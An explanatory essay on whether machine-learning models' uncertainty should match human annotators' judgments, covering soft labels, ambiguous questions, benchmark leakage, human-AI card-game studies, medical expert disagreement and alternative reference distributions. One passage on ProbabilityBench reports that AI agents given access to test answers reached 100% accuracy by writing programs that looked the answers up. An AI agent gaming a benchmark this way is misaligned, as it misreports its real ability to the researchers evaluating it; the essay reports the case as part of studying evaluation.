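Suppose a network looks at an image of a digit and assigns a probability of 0.6 to 4 and 0.4 to 9. If 60% of people would call it a 4 and 40% a 9, the network has forecast their answers perfectly. If everyone would call it a 9, the forecast is badly wrong, with a KL divergence of 1.32 bits. A user sees the same two probabilities in both cases and has no annotators' answers to compare them with.

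*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any number of classes K, every output exactly matches one reference distribution and has a KL divergence of at least log K from another. Nothing calculated from the output alone can therefore show how far the model is from the right distribution. The proof shows that both cases are possible, not that they are equally common. When every question has one right answer, a spread-out output is usually a good sign that the model is far from the right distribution.

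A model's uncertainty is a much weaker sign of error when the question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of asking what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. The answer could be "anagram" or "dyslexia", so a model may hesitate even though it knows both. Across the paper's question sets, uncertainty measures tracked errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones.

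They then trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for the rest, and combined the two using an estimate of ambiguity. This improved some uncertainty measures by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale of how well they identify wrong answers. It also helped with language models that other researchers had trained to give varied answers where several are reasonable, so teaching a model to reflect ambiguity evidently doesn't remove the need to estimate its mistakes separately.

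Training a model on soft labels may bring its probabilities closer to people's but leave its users worse at spotting errors, if they mistake human disagreement about an item for a gap in the model's knowledge. To conclude that people can trust the model's uncertainty, researchers have to count the errors that remain after people check the cases it flags.

### From digits to other images, text and medicine

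Pavlovic and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for natural images, medicine or language, where uncertainty has other sources. A photograph may leave out the relevant object, a scan may be unclear without the patient's history, and a sentence's meaning may depend on what the speaker intended.

The most general result, that training on people's answers brings models closer to people, is likely to transfer best. It also held for photographs and some kinds of text, though the correlations and gains varied widely. The size of the effect on digits is therefore a poor guide to its size elsewhere. The failure of the synthetic labels may be specific to the classifiers that produced them.

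Soft labels may affect large models differently from small networks. LeNet learned about digits only from the labels in the experiment. A large model has already been trained on enormous amounts of data before it receives any soft labels, so a few thousand of them may change how it expresses uncertainty more than which inputs it treats as ambiguous. It could also memorise the labels. Size alone doesn't seem to make models' uncertainty more like people's, since Moore and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models, although all the models they tested were small by current standards.

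A match with one population may not carry over to another. Suppose people read a shape as either a 1 or a 7, and 80% read it as a 1 in one country but only 30% do in another. A model that exactly matches the first country is at a total variation distance of 0.50 from the second. Averaging the two countries equally gives 55%, which is at a distance of 0.25 from each.

Networks trained on the probabilities given by CIFAR-10S annotators also predicted the votes of the separate group who had labelled CIFAR-10H, which is some reassurance that results carry over from one group to another. But both groups came from online work platforms and judged familiar objects such as cats and trucks. A stronger test would be to train a network on one country's answers and score it on another's. The digit testbed has too few annotators per country for this, so researchers would first need to collect more answers.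 They would also need to measure how closely people in one country match those in the other, because a network trained on French answers can't reasonably be expected to match Americans better than other French people do.

### When the test answers are public

The digit dataset is available online with its soft labels, so a future model may have seen the test images and the votes during training. It could then reproduce the answers of six particular people, including their accidental clicks.

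Sampling error makes memorisation of the published labels detectable. Suppose that, for each of many images, 90% of people would answer 4 and 10% would answer 9, and that the published labels come from six votes per image. The table shows the average Brier scores (lower is better) of a model that predicts the true split and one that has memorised the published votes.

| Model | Against the published votes | Against six new people's votes |
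|---|---|---|
| Knows the 90/10 split | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Memorised the published votes | 0 | 0.06 |

Memorised answers look perfect against the original votes, but they score worse than the true split of human judgments once new people judge the same images. A score far better than the true split would be expected to get is therefore a warning sign of memorisation. A testbed's builders could check for it by keeping some votes private or paying a second group of annotators later.

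*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related problem with AI agents that write prediction programs. The benchmark consists of simulated cases for which the exact probability of each outcome is known. When agents could read the test answers, some reached 100% accuracy, often by writing programs that looked the answers up. The researchers also scored the same predictions by how often they would be right if the outcomes were drawn again. By that measure, the agents' average accuracy was below the best achievable from the information in the cases.

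Even if the test labels have not leaked, a network trained on the digit dataset can learn the habits of the annotators who labelled the test images. Once many developers have tuned their models on this dataset, good scores may reflect familiarity with one questionnaire and one group of people.

### Should a model share people's doubts?

A testbed's score treats human uncertainty as the standard, but whether that is a good standard depends on the task.

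The case for matching a model's uncertainty to people's is strongest where people's judgment defines the answer. Suppose a company wants to know how many readers would find an advertisement offensive, and representative readers split 70/30. A model that gives 99% to the majority view is wrong, and no later event could prove it right. The same applies to a sign painter who wants to know whether drivers will read a digit correctly.

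Moore and colleagues also suggest that people may work better with a model whose uncertainty resembles their own, because they could safely apply what they have learned from dealing with other people. For example, someone who expects a colleague to hesitate over a smudged digit might find it easier to work with software that is also uncertain about it. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

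Human uncertainty is a poor standard for a machine when the correct answer doesn't depend on what people think. A mail-sorting machine, for example, has to identify the digit the writer intended. If six in ten people shown a postcode digit by itself read it as a 4, but only a 9 fits the street name, a machine that also has the street name should give the 9 a probability close to 1. The group's uncertainty is still reasonable, because they saw only the digit.

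People can also be unsure about something a better observer could detect. Suppose ten doctors split evenly over whether a scan shows cancer, and a biopsy later confirms that it does. In a testbed built from their votes, a model that gave cancer a probability of 0.50 would get a better score than one that gave 0.95, because the first would match the doctors exactly and the second would be at a total variation distance of 0.45 from them. The less useful model would also score better if all ten doctors had confidently missed the cancer, since the best score would go to a model that missed it too.

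Moore and colleagues also offer a counterargument to their point about familiarity, which is that people and models may make up for each other's weaknesses if they doubt different things. A second reader who makes all the same mistakes as the first adds nothing, but an equally accurate one who errs on different cases can help if the two have some way to tell which of them to believe. This is difficult. The people who watched the puzzle recordings accepted wrong placements almost as often as right ones.

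### Does aligned confidence improve joint decisions?

The most direct evidence on this question comes from a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), which about 400 people played for 24 rounds each. In each round, the game drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 of the 65, stated how confident they were that the drawn card was red, and guessed its colour. They then saw an AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess.

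The researchers call the AI's confidence perfectly aligned with the player's if the chance of red never falls when either or both of them rise. Write h for the player's confidence and b for the AI's. The condition is

Pr( red | h, b ) ≤ Pr( red | h′, b′ ), whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

A player at 30% and an AI at 80% can be perfectly aligned, as long as a higher number from either means that red is at least as likely.

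The AI's confidence was right on average, but for any particular pile it was somewhat too high or too low. In three of the groups the AI was the same, and the researchers varied only which cards the players saw:

| Cards shown to players | Largest alignment error |
|---|---|
| An unbiased sample | 0.06 |
| A sample biased in the opposite direction to the AI's error | 0.10 |
| A sample biased in the same direction as the AI's error | 0.20 |

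When their first guess was wrong, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better colour more often than players in the worst-aligned group, by an estimated difference of at least 15 percentage points. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez present this as evidence that alignment makes AI advice more useful.

The design also supports the argument for different blind spots. In the worst-aligned group, the AI and the player erred in the same direction. If 45% of a pile was red and the AI overestimated that share, the player also saw too many red cards, so the AI was likely to confirm the mistake. In the group with opposite biases, a player who saw too many red cards had an AI that underestimated red. Whenever the player's bias made a mostly black pile look red, the AI's number was below 50%, which correctly indicated black. So alignment in this sense can be high because people and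 the AI make different mistakes, which is nearly the opposite of matching their uncertainty item by item.

A fourth group gives a cleaner test of changing the AI. Its players saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers adjusted the AI's confidence to account for each player's own confidence, based on games played by 302 other people. The adjustment reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for an improvement was strong when a player's first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

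Alignment also doesn't guarantee useful advice. An AI that repeated the player's confidence would meet the alignment condition whenever that confidence was a reliable guide, but would give the player no new information. A testbed that scores how closely the AI's confidence matches the player's can't distinguish this AI from one that reached the same number independently.

### Learning when to follow the AI

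People who use the same system repeatedly could learn when to trust it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows mathematically why alignment should make this easier. Suppose a person has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten. Without alignment, the person may have to learn the best decision for each of the 40 combinations separately. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence, and say yes when the AI's confidence is above the relevant cut-off.

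The researchers measure regret, the total benefit lost while learning the best rule, compared with someone who knew it from the start. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(HBT). Under perfect alignment, their method's regret grows no faster than √(HT log T), however many levels of confidence the AI has.

They then ran learning programs on data from the card game and from four earlier tasks in which people had received AI advice. Programs that looked for cut-offs learned faster in all four card-game groups and in three of the four earlier tasks, even though alignment was imperfect. No people took part in this stage, so the results show what can be learned from the data rather than how quickly a person would learn it.

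In all four tasks, the AI's confidence was a noisy average of human annotators' confidence. This worked well enough for judging the period of a painting, detecting sarcasm and recognising a city. It failed for guessing from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, where higher AI confidence did not reliably mean a higher chance that they did. Copying people's confidence may be a poor strategy where people are bad at the task, but one failure can't establish that this was the reason.

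Human confidence can also change in response to the AI. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. While they worked with the AI, their confidence moved towards the AI's. The shift persisted when they worked alone again, but it was smaller for people who learned immediately whether each answer was right. The shift also changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

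If users' judgments closely match a model's after months of use, the users may have adapted to the model. An auditor who wants to know whether the model resembles people has to collect people's judgments before they see its output. Even this may not be enough if those people regularly use similar systems elsewhere.

### Expert disagreement in medicine

Specialists often disagree about how to label a medical image, and errors can harm patients. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (Khalin, Zaychenkova et al., 2026) uses this disagreement to help decide which cases a person should check.

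They first train several networks on hard labels. They then make a copy of each one and train the copies further on the experts' average votes. For a question with two possible answers, the uncertainty about a case is

U = Var(p) + mean( q(1 − q) )

where p is the probability from each original network and q is the probability from each copy. The first term is high when the original networks disagree with one another. The second is high when the copies predict that experts would be divided. If two original networks give 0.9 and 0.7, the first term is 0.01. If both copies give 0.6, the second is 0.24, so the total is 0.25.

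To test the method, the researchers ranked cases by this total, set aside the most uncertain ones as if sending them to an expert, and measured performance on the rest. On their measure of uncertainty quality, the method improved on the next best by 50% in an image classification task and by 49% in outlining structures in retinal photographs. The gains were smaller for biomedical questions (9%) and lung scans (7%).

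This test is closer to evidence of usefulness than a match with votes, because it measures whether the model's uncertainty identifies errors. It also doesn't require a single number to represent both disagreement and the model's ignorance. But the result depends on the source of the correct labels. If they come from the same experts, a divided vote makes the label less reliable, so a model that predicts disagreement will seem to predict its own errors. Labels from biopsies or later diagnoses would show whether it also identifies cases where the patient would have been harmed. The test also doesn't show how doctors would respond to the warnings.

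### References that don't depend on annotators

In ProbabilityBench, Dai and colleagues avoid noisy votes by writing the rules that produce each outcome. In three simulated settings, a model predicts whether a journal will accept a paper, a company will default on its debt or an AI worker has leaked a secret. The model reads a short memo that leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome. Because the researchers know the rules, they can calculate exactly how likely each outcome is given what the memo reveals.

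The leak is the simplest to calculate. The secret is one letter, and the worker files each report under a random 16-letter code. In half the cases, the worker replaces one letter of the code with the secret, at a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose a memo reveals that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and the letter at the relevant position is h. If the worker leaked the secret, the chance of seeing an h there is 1/8. If not, it is 1/26. Since both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a leak is

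(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 ≈ 0.765.

A sample of six people could not give such a precise reference. Dai and colleagues used the reference to compare 16 models, after showing each one 25 memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest for the other two settings. More examples did not always help. GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence for peer review rose from 0.199 nats with no examples to 0.411 nats with 50.

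Exact probabilities also make it possible to test the scores themselves. The researchers applied a standard estimate of calibration error across subgroups to the true probabilities. Ideally the result would have been zero, but it was above zero at every sample size they tried because the outcomes are random. An auditor working with real data could mistake that noise for a fault in the model.

The exact probability is the right answer only for someone who knows the rules. The memos do not reveal which position in the code matters, and even a perfect reasoner might not work it out from 25 examples, so a model's divergence from the exact probability reflects both poor judgment and a lack of evidence. The benchmark also can't show whether people would find a case ambiguous, and its invented rules for peer review may not resemble those of any real journal.

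Tomov and colleagues instead use real questions with several valid answers. They counted how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, checked that the text states the relevant fact, and converted the counts into reference probabilities. For a request to name one princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from one existing dataset and 2,553 from another.

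On ordinary trivia questions, the entropy of Gemma 3 12B's answers did well at ranking cases by how far the model was from the reference, scoring 0.91 (0.5 is chance). It scored 0.55 and 0.66 on the two ambiguous sets, where other methods also did much worse. Annotators' votes could support a similar test, but collecting enough votes for 3,000 factual questions would be expensive, and many people would not know the answers.

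It is less clear that a model should match the counts. For a question asking for one part of the fire triangle, mentions in Wikipedia give probabilities of about 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that answers "oxygen" 98% of the time and divides the rest evenly has a KL divergence of about 2.2 nats from these frequencies, although all its answers are correct. Tomov and colleagues call this divergence epistemic uncertainty, but here it reflects a harmless tendency to give one correct answer more often than the others. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies even with unlimited data. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses both annotators' votes and these counts as "ground-truth ambiguity", although votes measure how people answer a question and counts measure how often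 writers mention each answer.

A third kind of reference specifies the cause of uncertainty instead of its amount. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) contains 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. Human annotators checked every question and edited or rejected the unsuitable ones. Five language models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on the single-answer questions, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.26 when several answers were acceptable. Across the methods tested, having several valid answers made models look more uncertain, while vague questions made them look less uncertain.

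| Reference | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-annotation | Whether a model is unsure where people are | Whether people are right to be unsure |
| Exact probabilities from simulated rules | How large a model's errors are, and how well scores measure them | Whether people would see the same ambiguity |
| Counts from a body of text | Whether uncertainty measures still work when several answers are valid | Whether a model should match the counts |
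| Matched questions | Which causes of uncertainty a method responds to | How uncertain a model should be |

Researchers could also use simulated cases to prepare a human testbed before paying for human answers. They could draw six outcomes for each ProbabilityBench memo, treat them as six annotators' votes and rank the models by each candidate score. Comparing those rankings with the one based on exact probabilities would show under which scores the best model still ranks first with only six votes per memo.
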